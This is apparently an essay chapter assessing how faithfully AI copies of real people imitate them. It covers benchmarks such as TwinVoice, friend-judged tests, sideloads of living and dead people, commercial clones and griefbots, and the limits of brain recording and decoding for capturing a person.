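A copy can match a person's writing style but get their opinions wrong, so researchers would like to score the two separately. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides imitation into *mindset coherence*, which covers opinions, memories and reasoning, and *linguistic expression*, which covers word choice, tone and sentence structure. Its 5,687 tasks come from a Chinese social network, the messaging service Telegram and eight out-of-copyright novels. In each task, a language model reads some of a person's or character's earlier words and a new message or scene, then must pick the real response from four options. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

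| Model | Social network | Telegram | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.9% | 41.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.9% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.9% | 84.4% | 90.2% |

The high scores on the right are less impressive than they look. Language models wrote the wrong answers for the novels and, by one of Du and colleagues' two accounts, for Telegram. A model could do well by picking out the answer a human had written, without learning anything about the person. The novels may also have been in its training data. On the social network, the wrong answers were real replies by other users, so a model could not rely on telling human from machine writing, and the best model was right only 54% of the time. Even this figure is inflated, because the researchers kept the tasks in which the person's real reply most resembled their earlier posts.

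Recognising a person's reply is also easier than writing one. In another version of the test, the model wrote its own reply, and GPT-5 picked the most in-character option from that reply and the three wrong answers. GPT-5's own replies were picked 48.5% of the time, the best result of any model. When GPT-5 rated replies from 1 to 5 for how closely they resembled what the person had actually written, its own averaged 2.13. A model might overrate its own work, although GPT-5's judgements matched those of human annotators nearly as closely as the annotators' matched one another's.

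Du and colleagues say that the models remain considerably below the human baseline, which comes from three annotators who tried fifty of the social network tasks. The annotators' majority vote was right on 66% and GPT-5 on 60%, a difference of three tasks. The annotators did not know the people they were judging, so the comparison shows only that GPT-5 recognises a person's reply about as well as strangers do.

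The models had strengths and weaknesses in both mindset and expression. They were best at matching a person's vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching tone and recalling facts from the person's past. A copy of Ruth with these strengths and weaknesses would use her words and share her view of hospital parking, but forget that she had complained about it on Tuesday. The abstract lists sentence structure instead of tone as a weakness, but also lists memory.

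### Friends as judges

Friends can readily notice a lapse of memory because they were often present at the event in question. Wellyanto and colleagues ran the human-only game described earlier, in which people tried to tell a target from a mutual friend, as preparation for their main experiment. The main experiment used the copy of their lead author, and the judges were twenty of his friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years. The friends did not know that a machine would be playing.

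In one round, the copy and a mutual friend each pretended to be the author, and the judge chose the copy as the real author in 7 of 10 games. In another, the author played against the copy, and the judges correctly identified him in 13 of 20 games.

Random guessing could easily have produced either result. If friends really can pick out the author 65% of the time, an experiment would need about 85 games to have an 80% chance of showing it, and this one had 20. The author was also at a disadvantage because he answered two chats at once, while a separate instance of the copy ran in each. The copy, however, ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was out of date well before the study appeared. So the experiment leaves open whether a current model would fool the author's friends, but it does show what they noticed.

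They mostly noticed that the copy overdid his style. It used too many emojis, and one friend saw the same greeting three times in the same format. Another pointed out that the author does say "let's gooooo", but usually at the end of a conversation, and the copy said it much too early. Counting how often each phrase appears would not reveal this mistake in timing. Similarly, a copy of Ruth could mention the kettle as often as she does and still be unconvincing because it mentioned it in the middle of an argument.

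The copy was also too agreeable. When one judge called it incompetent, it did not react, whereas the author would have argued back. During another game the real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, and the copy had the remark in its input but did not follow up on it. Some of this passivity may come from the prompt's instruction to stay on topic. The copy also repeated itself, despite an instruction not to.

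Guo and colleagues give an example of the same blandness. Asked whether big cities or small towns appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities, for the people and the experience. A copy given relevant old messages but not fine-tuned praised the opportunities in cities, asked whether the other person liked quiet towns, and added that competition in cities was intense. The reply sounds like an assistant trying not to offend anyone, and the friends ranked it near the bottom.

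Recognising that kind of reply requires experience of chatbots but no knowledge of the volunteer. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), a paper on detecting machine writing, reports that in Shi and colleagues' three-minute chats the best predictors of whether someone would detect a friend's copy were how often the two friends texted each other and how much the person had used AI. As models' replies become less recognisable as AI writing, experience with AI should help less, leaving friends to rely only on what they know about the person being imitated.

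Closeness can also help a human impostor. In Wellyanto's human-only games, the judges in the closest group were wrong every time, while those in the next two closest groups were right every time. With ten groups this may be chance, but it makes sense that people who know each other very well can do good impressions of each other.

Developers can try to remove the overdone style by training a copy to fool a judge. Ordinary fine-tuning does not directly penalise a reply that no human would send. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to judge which of two replies came from a real user and which came from an AI imitating that user, so that training can reward imitations that fool it. People also read the histories of ten users and made the same choice for each. Such training could teach a copy of Ruth to mention the kettle less often. But these judges knew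 the users only from their conversations with AI assistants, so they couldn't penalise a copy for forgetting a bachelor party.

The experiments have important gaps. The friends in these studies judged copies built on models that were small or old by 2026. Guo and colleagues excluded the volunteer's immediate relatives from the panel, and no target in these experiments took a blind test comparing their own replies with a copy's. People who pay for commercial copies often describe how lifelike they are, but they know they are talking to a machine and may want to be convinced.

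### What longer contact would change

The longest of these conversations lasted ten minutes. A fraudster may need no more than that, but a copy that replaced Ruth in her family's group chat would have to keep up the imitation for months, and small clues add up. Suppose her sister can guess correctly 55% of the time whether a single message is really Ruth's. She makes a separate guess about each message and goes with the majority at the end, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

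If her guesses are independent, the number of correct ones after *n* messages is close to a bell curve with a mean of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is her accuracy on one message. The majority is right when that number exceeds half of *n*. The mean therefore lies above the halfway mark by this many standard deviations:

z = (p − 0.5) × √n ÷ √(p(1 − p))

For 100 messages, z is 0.05 × 10 ÷ 0.497, or about 1.0. Her chance of being right is then 84%, because a bell curve has 84% of its area above a point one standard deviation below its mean. For 400 messages, z doubles to about 2.0 and her chance of being right is 98%.

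| Messages | Right 51% of the time on each | Right 55% | Right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 400 | 66% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The middle column roughly matches what Wellyanto and colleagues observed. The author sent about twelve messages in each game against his copy. A judge who was right about each message 55% of the time would choose correctly in 63% of games, and his friends did so in 65%. If the friends really could judge each message that accurately, they would identify the same copy after about a month of ordinary texting. If they were only guessing, which is also consistent with the data, a month of texting would not help them.

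The assumption of independence makes the sister's task look easier than it is. Suppose she believes that Ruth never uses exclamation marks, when Ruth often does. She will make the same mistake about every cheerful message, and reading more of them won't correct it. If the correlation between her errors on any two messages is 0.05, 400 messages are worth only about 19 independent ones. Her chance of being right is then about 67%, and it would be about the same if she read ten thousand.

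Counting votes also makes her task look harder by giving every message the same weight. Most messages could have come from anybody, and a sensible judge would ignore them, but a few are nearly decisive. If Ruth's sister asks what their mother used to call the cat and gets a wrong answer or a polite change of subject, she will phone Ruth without waiting for another 399 messages.

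## What working copies of real people show

Outside the laboratory, friends, employees and relatives have talked to copies of real people for weeks or months. Nobody set these copies up as tests, and most users knew they were talking to a machine. These copies still show what happens when a copy is built from plenty of data and runs long enough for its faults to appear.

### Building a sideload

The word "sideloading" comes from Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die makes a model of himself to help his son, and keeps adjusting it to match himself. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how to do something similar with a language model. Turchin, who works on digital immortality, tried it on himself.

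One builder begins by sorting facts about the person into three groups, according to how well they predict behaviour. Core facts, such as age, native language and anything else that affects daily life, go into the prompt, where the model can use all of them in every reply. He recommends at least 100 of these and preferably 500. Long-term memories, such as the name of a school literature teacher, go into a searchable store, and software retrieves them when they seem relevant. Losing a few does little harm, because people forget things too. Putting a stray memory among the core facts is worse, because the copy will keep mentioning it. The third group is historical facts, which are on record somewhere but which the person has often forgotten. The builder searches these for anything that belongs in the first two groups and leaves out the rest.

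For Ruth, smoking and refusing weekend shifts would be core facts, and her old payslips would be historical. The stolen twenty pounds is harder to classify. She rarely thinks about it, which makes it a long-term memory, but it has affected how she handles other people's money ever since.

The prompt also contains about thirty rules that Turchin uses for every sideload. They specify where the model should look for facts, and require it to write out the person's thoughts, actions and surroundings as well as their words. The style comes from a separate file of old chats. Turchin sets the scene on a normal day, because a copy placed in a scene where it has just come back from the dead behaves in ways that have little to do with the person.

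Turchin, the target, then tests the copy by asking it about his school, his friends and what he did in particular years. If it gets a fact wrong, he adds facts. If it sounds wrong, he adds samples of his writing or a rule such as "be less rude". Then he tests it again.

After about a month, he estimated that his sideload got 70% of facts right and 20% of his "vibe", his term for style and personality. It produced almost no original ideas. When he asked it for an interesting tweet and posted the result, usually nobody responded.

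These figures are his own estimates, though he also showed samples to two friends. The 70% is probably too high as a measure of what the copy knows about him, because he asks each version a standard set of questions and then fixes the mistakes. He acknowledges that he knows which questions to expect and has already written the answers. He estimates that he has recorded about 1,000 of the 10,000 pages of memories he could write down. He also warns that a person who spends weeks judging a copy may start to talk like it, which would raise the score even if the copy had not improved.

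Turchin and Sitelew list fifteen faults in the copy of Turchin. It was more vulgar and aggressive than he was, and made up memories to match, probably because of stereotypes about people of his age and nationality. When given a complex question, it went back to answering like an AI assistant and used knowledge he didn't have. It recited facts like a search engine, and often answered personal questions without taking into account why that person was asking. Several of these faults resemble the stereotyping and hyper-rationality that Peng and colleagues measured in digital twins.

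Another fault was that the copy sometimes seemed to understand Turchin better than he understood himself. It traced his interest in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing, to events in his kindergarten. He had never made the connection but found it logical. It could still be false, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments also gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made.

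### A sideload of a dead man

Unlike Turchin, Igor Kiriluk could not tell his copy when it was wrong. Kiriluk, a Russian scientist who organised Moscow's first effective altruism meetup, died suddenly in September 2022. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes the sideload that an acquaintance began building in January 2026. The data came to about 4,000 pages, including 2,000 pages of private messages, 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and memories and recordings from his mother. Kiriluk never kept a diary, so there was no private record of his thoughts.

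Each reply goes through about 25 steps. The software loads the copy's memories, then chooses a mood, a physical complaint and a place in the virtual garden where the copy "lives". One language model, Claude, plans the reply, another, Gemini, writes it, and Claude edits the result. The maker divided the work this way after finding that Claude alone wrote too neatly to sound like Kiriluk and Gemini alone drifted out of character. To stop the copy from repeating itself, the software picks complaints at random and blocks each one for a while after use. After the copy mentions diabetes, for example, it won't do so again for 25 messages. This makes the conversation more varied, but complaints picked at random can't show how Kiriluk would have felt that day.

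His closest friend, Sergey Kamenev, wrote that the model conveyed his style, slang and interests "with high accuracy". Other people reacted badly, which the maker attributes mostly to their Christianity or their beliefs about consciousness. Neither reaction is good evidence about accuracy. Kamenev had dreamed that Kiriluk's sideload phoned him to suggest celebrating his birthday, and that dream started the project.

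The copy ran for more than 740 sessions in its first 22 days. Its maker acknowledges that it often forgets things, keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD, and needs its errors corrected by hand every day. The repeated mentions of the PhD show how hard it is to judge such a copy, because Kiriluk may well have brought it up often himself, and nobody can now ask him whether the copy mentions it too often.

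If someone told an early version that an article of Kiriluk's had come out months ago, it acknowledged this but later said again that it ought to finish the article. The maker added a file of current facts that overrides older ones. The software updates this file after every conversation and gives extra weight to information from six trusted people.

This solution may gradually make the copy less like Kiriluk. The original record is 4.2 megabytes of text, and the copy added 1.8 megabytes of memories in its first 22 days. At that rate, its new memories would outgrow the original record after about 51 days (4.2 ÷ 1.8 × 22). Living people also change through conversation, but some of the copy's new text is the model's own mistakes, and his friends supply the corrections. After a year, the copy might depend more on what they remember and like about him than on what he wrote.

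### Stand-ins at work and at home

Copies of living people are easier to check, though their owners seem to rely mostly on their own impressions. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes one that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, built with Claude. He gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, and at first used it to draft text. It captured his thinking so well, in his view, that he opened it to more than 1,000 employees, who can test ideas on it before taking them to him. But an employee who gets a plausible reply can't tell whether Allaire would have given it.

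Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast about product management, has a software copy of himself that holds about 100 conversations a day. When a reporter told it she wanted to sell peanut brittle to children, it replied that her real customers were their parents. Many business advisers would give the same sensible advice, so it is weak evidence that the copy resembles Rachitsky. He made the copy with software from Delphi, a company he advises.

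Some people refuse to use a copy, however good it is. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his AI double. "They actually want to meet me," he told The Straits Times. Their refusal shows that they valued his attention, but it doesn't show whether the copy answered as he would have.

Sentience, an assistant released in March 2026, builds a copy of its user from their e-mails, Slack messages, notes and social media. A Fast Company reporter used it for about a week and called it the most natural-sounding chatbot they had ever talked to. It imitated the reporter's writing quirks almost uncannily and predicted their opinions on design news. The person being copied judged the copy, which is better than relying on the maker's judgment. But the reporter saw the copy's predictions before deciding whether to agree with them, and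 it is easy to agree with a reasonable opinion just attributed to you.

*Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the neuroscientist Sarah Baldeo made an AI copy of herself for her fifteen-year-old son to consult while she was away. She gave it screenshots of their texts and documents setting out her values and the family rules. Her son asked it how to persuade his real mother to let him go to a coffee shop in Chicago, instead of arguing with the copy itself. The copy stopped speaking as Baldeo and referred to her in the third person, beginning its answer with "Your mom very much values new experiences". Baldeo said afterwards that she felt manipulated by her own reasoning.

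An ordinary chatbot might have suggested the same argument as the copy, because many mothers would say they value new experiences. Baldeo's son could have asked one to check. The copy may still have found an argument that works on Baldeo in particular.

In all these cases the target chose to have a copy, but Colleague.skill, a free Chinese program, lets people copy somebody they work with. According to the South China Morning Post, its developer, Zhou Tianyi, built it in under four hours for when a colleague quits and leaves a heap of neglected documents. ForkLog reports that users upload material including work chats, e-mails, spreadsheets and audio recordings. The technical report, *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, explains that the program writes two sets of instructions for a language model, one on how the person works and makes decisions and the other on how they communicate.

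The person who corrects the copy is usually not the target. The program's instructions, which skills.sh's *create-colleague* reproduces, tell the model to revise a copy when the user makes a comment in Chinese such as "he wouldn't do that" or "he should be". If Ruth's ward manager made a copy of her this way, he would correct it to match his idea of her. He has never heard her views on smoking, and he might think she refuses to work Saturdays out of laziness.

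BestHub's *When a Colleague Is Cloned into an AI* quotes sample replies from the project's own description. When someone asks whether the colleague introduced a bug, the copy asks whether the release times match and points out that other things changed too. The reply is funny because it fits a familiar type of programmer, but that also makes it poor evidence that the program can copy an individual. The project has 18,500 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but these measure how many people liked the idea, not how many compared a copy with the colleague.

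### Researchers who copied themselves

Companies that sell copies of the dead have an advantage over Zhou because the people copied can't complain. In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) avoided this problem by using their own data in four such services, spending about two days on each.

Two of the services, Almaya and HereAfter, mostly organise recordings and play them back. The researchers gave each one twenty recorded memories. These services don't generate new material, so they avoid attributing to people things they never said, but they can't answer a question the person never recorded an answer to.

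The other two generate new replies. You, Only Virtual asked for a description of the target, so one researcher entered that she was funny, kind, energetic and driven, and loved her family dearly. The copy kept repeating these phrases. It also switched between "I" and "she", and many of its replies were generic. The intended user of one copy said its voice was "too posh" and had the wrong accent.

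Séance AI wrote formally when the researchers gave it e-mails, and in short, excited sentences with emojis when they gave it WhatsApp messages. It could not switch between these styles depending on whom it was addressing, as real people do. It was also always cheerful, even when the subject was the person's death by drowning. The systems sometimes invented memories.

Kidd described more faults in a later interview, which the Greek site Newsbomb reported in *Ερευνήτρια δημιούργησε ψηφιακό αντίγραφο του εαυτού της με AI*. She said the copies contradicted their earlier statements, lost their train of thought, and offered a generic, average version of a human being. This agrees with the finding that copies of different people are too similar.

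The researchers could recognise an invented memory because the copies were based on their own lives. But they admit they doubted these services from the start, so they may have noticed faults more readily than a customer would. The Séance AI copy combined data from both researchers, so there was no single person for it to resemble. They tried the services in late 2024, with at most a few dozen recordings and some messages, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model could do with ten years of messages.

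### What users forgive

Bereaved people can be much easier to please. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people chat with copies of dead relatives and friends. Each participant briefly described the person's character and way of speaking. A researcher entered this description into GPT-4, lightly edited its replies and sent them on, so each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. Participants spent about twenty minutes each with a copy that spoke as the dead person and one that spoke about them in the third person.

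CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost* reports that all 16 participants said they would use the technology again. One woman said of the first kind, "I can see her. I can feel her." Each copy had only a few facts to draw on, compared with 4,000 pages for Kiriluk's. Much of the likeness must therefore have come from the participants' own memories, which makes a strong emotional reaction poor evidence that a copy is accurate.

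Participants readily forgave factual errors, but not words the real person wouldn't have used. A copy of one man's stepfather called him "champ", which his stepfather would never have done, and the man nearly ended the session. "Once it sounded off, I just couldn't get back into it," he told the researchers. Another participant noticed that the copy of her grandmother used Spanish endearments her grandmother didn't use. These complaints are better evidence than the praise, because the participants had wanted the copies to succeed and could name the exact word that was wrong.

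Participants often praised the copies for sentences that would suit almost anybody. One copy asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?", and the participant wondered how it had known to raise that. People find horoscopes accurate because they are similarly general. Another woman thought the copy that described her grandmother in the third person was more like her grandmother than the copy that spoke as her. Her grandmother used to talk at people without listening, and the third-person copy's long descriptions happened to sound similar.

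Families who make their own copies can be just as forgiving. KVNU describes a family chatbot that first asked who Mark was, then invented a road trip in which the two got lost. The father, Jason Gowin, said the story was completely made up but saw no reason to hold an AI to a higher standard than a parent. The University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* reports that a man called Anthony was still chatting with a copy of his cousin almost two years after the cousin died, although he had never managed to reproduce his cousin's accent.

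Anthony's two years of use show that a copy can remain good company despite an obvious fault, but not that the copy is accurate. People who are disappointed by their copies probably stop using them, so the long-term users we hear about are likely to be the satisfied ones.

In one reported case, the user did not know she was talking to a copy. A Chinese family hired a businessman to make a video copy of a man who had died, so that his elderly mother would not find out about his death. Futurism's *Eternal Sunshine of the AI Mind* says the businessman worked from photographs, videos and audio recordings. The copy told her that her son had moved to another city and couldn't visit. *Dead Son Keeps Talking to His Mother for a Year*, by de Boer, quotes the copy as saying it was too busy earning money.

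If the story is accurate, the copy passed a harder test than any laboratory test, because a mother accepted it as her son for about a year. But she had no reason to suspect a machine, and the excuse "too busy" could end any awkward conversation. The businessman also sells such copies, and the public doesn't hear about the ones that failed to convince a customer's mother.

### Answers sealed in advance

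None of these cases includes the target's own answer, recorded before anyone saw the copy's. Recording one is not hard while the target is alive.

Suppose an engineer has gathered his material for a sideload of Ruth. Someone who knows neither of them writes 200 questions. Some are the kind her friends and colleagues ask, and others are about choices she has never faced. Ruth writes her answers before she starts correcting the copy, so that she can't pick up its phrases, and a third person keeps her answers sealed. Two weeks later, she answers the same questions again. The engineer then settles on one version of the copy, which gets one attempt at each question.

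Ruth's friends see her sealed answer beside the copy's, in random order, and choose the one they think is hers. If they can't tell the difference, they will be right about half the time. If a friend's true accuracy is 60%, 200 pairs give roughly an 80% chance of showing that the friend does better than guessing. The friends should earn money for correct choices, as the judges did in the human-only games that Wellyanto and colleagues ran, so that they have a reason to look for mistakes.

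A friend might also reject the copy's answer just because it sounds like a machine. To allow for this, some pairs should include an answer written by Ruth's sister, pretending to be Ruth. If friends detect the sister as often as the copy, the copy imitates Ruth about as well as a close relative does.

People who have never met Ruth should judge the content. An editor first rewrites all the answers in the same plain English, and the judges then decide whether each one agrees with her sealed answer. Suppose Ruth's own second answers agree 82% of the time, the sideload's answers 70%, and answers from a copy given only her age, job and town 62%. The sideload has then covered 8 of the 20 points between the simplest copy and Ruth's own consistency, or 40%, by the measure applied earlier to Park and colleagues' interview copies.

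The closest existing experiment is the blind ranking by Guo and colleagues, which used 60 questions, half small talk and half about opinions. It had no human impostor and no second set of answers from the volunteer, and it tested single replies instead of conversations.

An executive could run a similar test during ordinary work. For one month, Allaire could answer a random sample of the questions employees asked his copy, before seeing its replies. Repeating this every few months would show whether changes in either Allaire or the copy were making their answers less alike.

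If the person has died, the maker can test the copy on real messages held back when building it. For Kiriluk, the maker could have left out the last two months of his correspondence, had the copy reply to the messages he received in that time, and asked friends who had never seen the originals to tell his replies from the copy's. But this tests the copy only on situations he faced. His mother agreed to the sideload, and the maker guesses that Kiriluk would have agreed too. Unless he wrote about the idea somewhere, neither his messages nor the copy's own answer can confirm that guess.

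## What recordings of a living brain can resolve

Anyone who builds a copy from messages, interviews or questionnaires can use only what the person has expressed. Ruth has never told anyone about the purse, and she may be wrong about why she refuses Saturdays. An engineer might hope to find the memory and the real reason by recording her brain, because both must have some physical basis there.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which communicate by electrical pulses called *spikes*, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. No instrument comes close to recording all of them in a living person. Some instruments cover the whole brain but mix together the activity of thousands or millions of neurons. Others record the spikes of individual neurons, but only in a few small patches.

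### What each instrument measures

| Instrument | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Several centimetres | Milliseconds |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | A centimetre or so at best | Milliseconds |
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood flow | Two or three millimetres | Several seconds |
| Surface electrodes | Voltages on the brain's surface | A few millimetres | Milliseconds |
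| Implanted microelectrodes | Spikes near each electrode | One neuron or a few | Under a millisecond |

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltages produced by electrical currents in the brain. It is cheap and fast, but the skull weakens and blurs the voltages, so each electrode picks up a mixture from a wide area. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same currents produce, and the skull distorts these fields much less. The MEG helmet used in *Relating Simple Sentence Representations in Deep Neural Networks and the Brain* (2019) had 306 sensors at 102 locations and took 1,000 readings a second.

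The signals that reach these sensors are so faint that researchers often average several recordings of the same event. In that study they averaged ten readings of each sentence. If the noise is random, this cuts it to 1/√10 of its original size, or about a third. An engineer could ask Ruth to read a sentence ten times, but couldn't use this method on her passing thoughts because she can't repeat them on request.

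Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, which increases where neurons have been active. The scans of American children used in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) divided the brain into cubes 2.4 millimetres across and recorded all of them every 0.8 seconds. The human cortex has roughly 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so one of these cubes would hold about 400,000 (2.4³ × 30,000). If half of those neurons became more active and half became less active, the scan might show no change.

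Blood flow also responds slowly. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) notes that each fMRI image reflects every word a person hears over several seconds. At 150 words a minute, six seconds of speech contains fifteen words.

Getting a sharper signal requires surgery to open the skull. Surface electrodes lie on the brain without entering it, and most people who have them are epilepsy patients whose doctors need to find where seizures start. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a 43-year-old woman with epilepsy had a flexible sheet of 256 electrodes placed over brain areas involved in hearing and speech. She read Chinese sentences aloud while a computer decoded them.

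Microelectrodes go into the brain itself. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from four paralysed people, each of whom had four to six arrays of 64 electrodes. Each electrode was 1.5 millimetres long. The equipment measured the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and counted how often it crossed a threshold, to estimate how many spikes nearby neurons were producing. These recordings are far more detailed than a scan, but they miss everything more than a fraction of a millimetre from an electrode.

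### One electrode for every 84 million neurons

The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded. A robot threads the implant's electrodes into the part of the cortex that controls the arms and hands, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which relies on the company's announcements, reports 21 participants as of January 2026, with trials in four countries and no approval from any health authority. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*, a post on a shop's blog, reports 26 as of June. Seven participants are in Britain, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

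Published accounts differ on whether the implant has 1,024 electrodes or 3,072. The higher number, which Basenor repeats, is for a prototype that Neuralink described in 2019 and tested in rats. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives 1,024 for the human version, and the London trial site lists "over 1,000". Neuralink's plans may have added to the confusion, because in summer 2025 it announced that it was aiming for about 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028.

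Many of the electrodes in Neuralink's first two participants did not work. In the first participant, some of the threads pulled back out of the brain after surgery, and Popular Science reports that 80% to 85% of the electrodes failed. Musk estimated that about 400 of the second participant's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals. Neuralink then changed its methods and reports an improved signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, although the improvement could have come from better software rather than more working electrodes.

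Even if every electrode works, the sample is tiny:

86,000,000,000 neurons ÷ 1,024 electrodes ≈ 84,000,000 neurons per electrode

With 400 working electrodes, there is one for every 215 million neurons, and with 25,000 there would be one for every 3.4 million. These ratios give only a rough idea of the scale, because an electrode can record from several neurons and two electrodes can record from the same one.

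Such a small sample is enough to control a cursor. According to Tesla Mag, a person without a disability transmits about 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, and several of Neuralink's participants have matched that. Zheng and Meister estimated about the same rate for human behaviour in general. A thousand electrodes can achieve this rate because the computer only has to decode where the person is trying to move their hand, and many of the neurons in that part of the cortex carry information about it. The same electrodes would be much worse at finding a memory of a purse, which could be stored almost anywhere else in the brain.

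*Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, published by The News International, reports that participants had recorded over 50,000 hours of brain activity by October 2026. The first participant had recorded more than 9,000 hours, or just over a year of continuous data. In one experiment, Neuralink trained a model on one participant's recordings and transferred it to another participant with 99% of its internal numbers unchanged. It still worked better than the decoder the second participant had been using. Most of what the model had learned must therefore be common to both people. This may reduce the time patients need to set up their implants, but it also means that a year of recordings can contain little person-specific information.

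How long it would take to cover every neuron depends on how fast the technology improves. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011) collected half a century of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Starting from 1,024, the number has to double 26.3 times to reach 86 billion:

7.4 × log₂(86,000,000,000 ÷ 1,024) ≈ 195 years

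Starting from the second participant's 400 electrodes adds only ten years. Shortening the doubling time makes more difference. Doubling every six years would cut the total to 158 years. In animals, some laboratories are well ahead of the old trend. In 2021, researchers used a microscope to record about a million neurons at once in the cortex of mice. Getting from there to a whole human brain would take about 121 years at Stevenson and Kording's rate. But the microscope detects light from neurons that the researchers have genetically altered to glow, and it can't record far below the surface.

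Neuralink plans to go from about 1,000 channels to 25,000 in three years, which would require doubling the number every eight months. At that pace, it would reach every neuron in about 17 years, but a company's three-year plan is a poor basis for such a long forecast. Even storing the data would be hard, because a complete recording would produce about 11 terabytes every second at one bit per neuron per millisecond.

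An engineer may not need to record every neuron, since neighbouring neurons often carry similar information. Nobody knows how many he would need to record to predict Ruth's decisions, as opposed to her hand movements.

### Reading language from outside the skull

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used fMRI to reconstruct stories people were hearing. Three people each spent 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories, and the researchers built a separate decoder for each person. A language model generated possible phrases, a second model predicted how that person's brain would respond to each one, and the decoder kept the phrases whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

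The decoder usually got the gist but not the wording. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which helped fund the work, gives an example in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). A participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It also produced rough descriptions of silent films participants watched. When participants imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output. *Mind captioning* (2025) describes another method that turns fMRI recordings into written descriptions of what people see or remember seeing.

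Researchers usually score decoders by *word error rate*, the number of words that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the original. Suppose Ruth hears "I can't work Saturday". If a decoder produces "she refuses weekend shifts", its error rate is 100% because all four words are wrong, even though the meaning is right. Producing "I can work Saturday" would reverse the meaning but give an error rate of only 25%. The Texas decoder's error rate was 92% to 94%. Matuschak points out in notes on the study that this makes the decoder look worse than it was. Still, a copy needs the target's wording as well as the gist, and the fluent English in this decoder's output came from the language model.

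The decoder worked only if participants cooperated, because they could defeat it by naming animals or silently telling themselves a different story. One person's decoder also did not work on anyone else. Airhart (2025), in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*, reports that the researchers can now adapt a decoder to a new person with about an hour of training instead of 16. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes how the adaptation can use silent films, by matching the new person's brain responses to those of someone who has seen the same films. The new person still has to lie still in a scanner for that hour.

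The best MEG results come from people who are typing. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 35 volunteers memorise short Spanish sentences and type them without seeing the result, while either MEG or EEG recorded their brain activity. The decoder, Brain2Qwerty, got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. For the best MEG participant, it got 19% wrong.

A second version followed in June 2026. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate was 39%. The best participant's was 22%, and half of that person's sentences were decoded with at most one wrong word. Accuracy kept rising with more data, so longer recordings may improve it further. The scanner fills a room, and the system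 is trained on typing, which the paralysed people it is meant for can't do (The Next Web, *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required*, 2026).

Brain2Qwerty seems to work mainly by detecting finger movements. The first version's wrong letters tended to be close to the right ones on the keyboard. When Lévy and colleagues had a program sort what the decoder had learned into two groups, the groups were the left-hand and right-hand keys. If Ruth can type, her phone already records every letter without a scanner, so these decoders add nothing for an engineer building a copy of her.

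They also remove some of what makes a person's writing recognisable. One volunteer meant to type "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks) but typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis". The decoder produced the correct sentence because its language model replaced unlikely strings of letters with likely ones. This helps a patient, but typos were among the clues that people mentioned in the experiments by Wellyanto and colleagues. The first version was also better at common words than rare ones. Even before the language model's corrections, it got 68% of characters wrong in words that were not in its training data. If Ruth has private words for things, a decoder of this kind is especially likely to get them wrong.

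Decoding is much harder when people only listen to speech. In October 2026, *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) gave 88% as the lowest word error rate for decoding heard sentences without surgery. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a MEG study that recorded each participant for ten hours and still got 65.8% of characters wrong. This difficulty helps to explain why Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports 61% of words correct for its typing system, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods. Typing, unlike listening, involves a distinct finger movement for nearly every letter.

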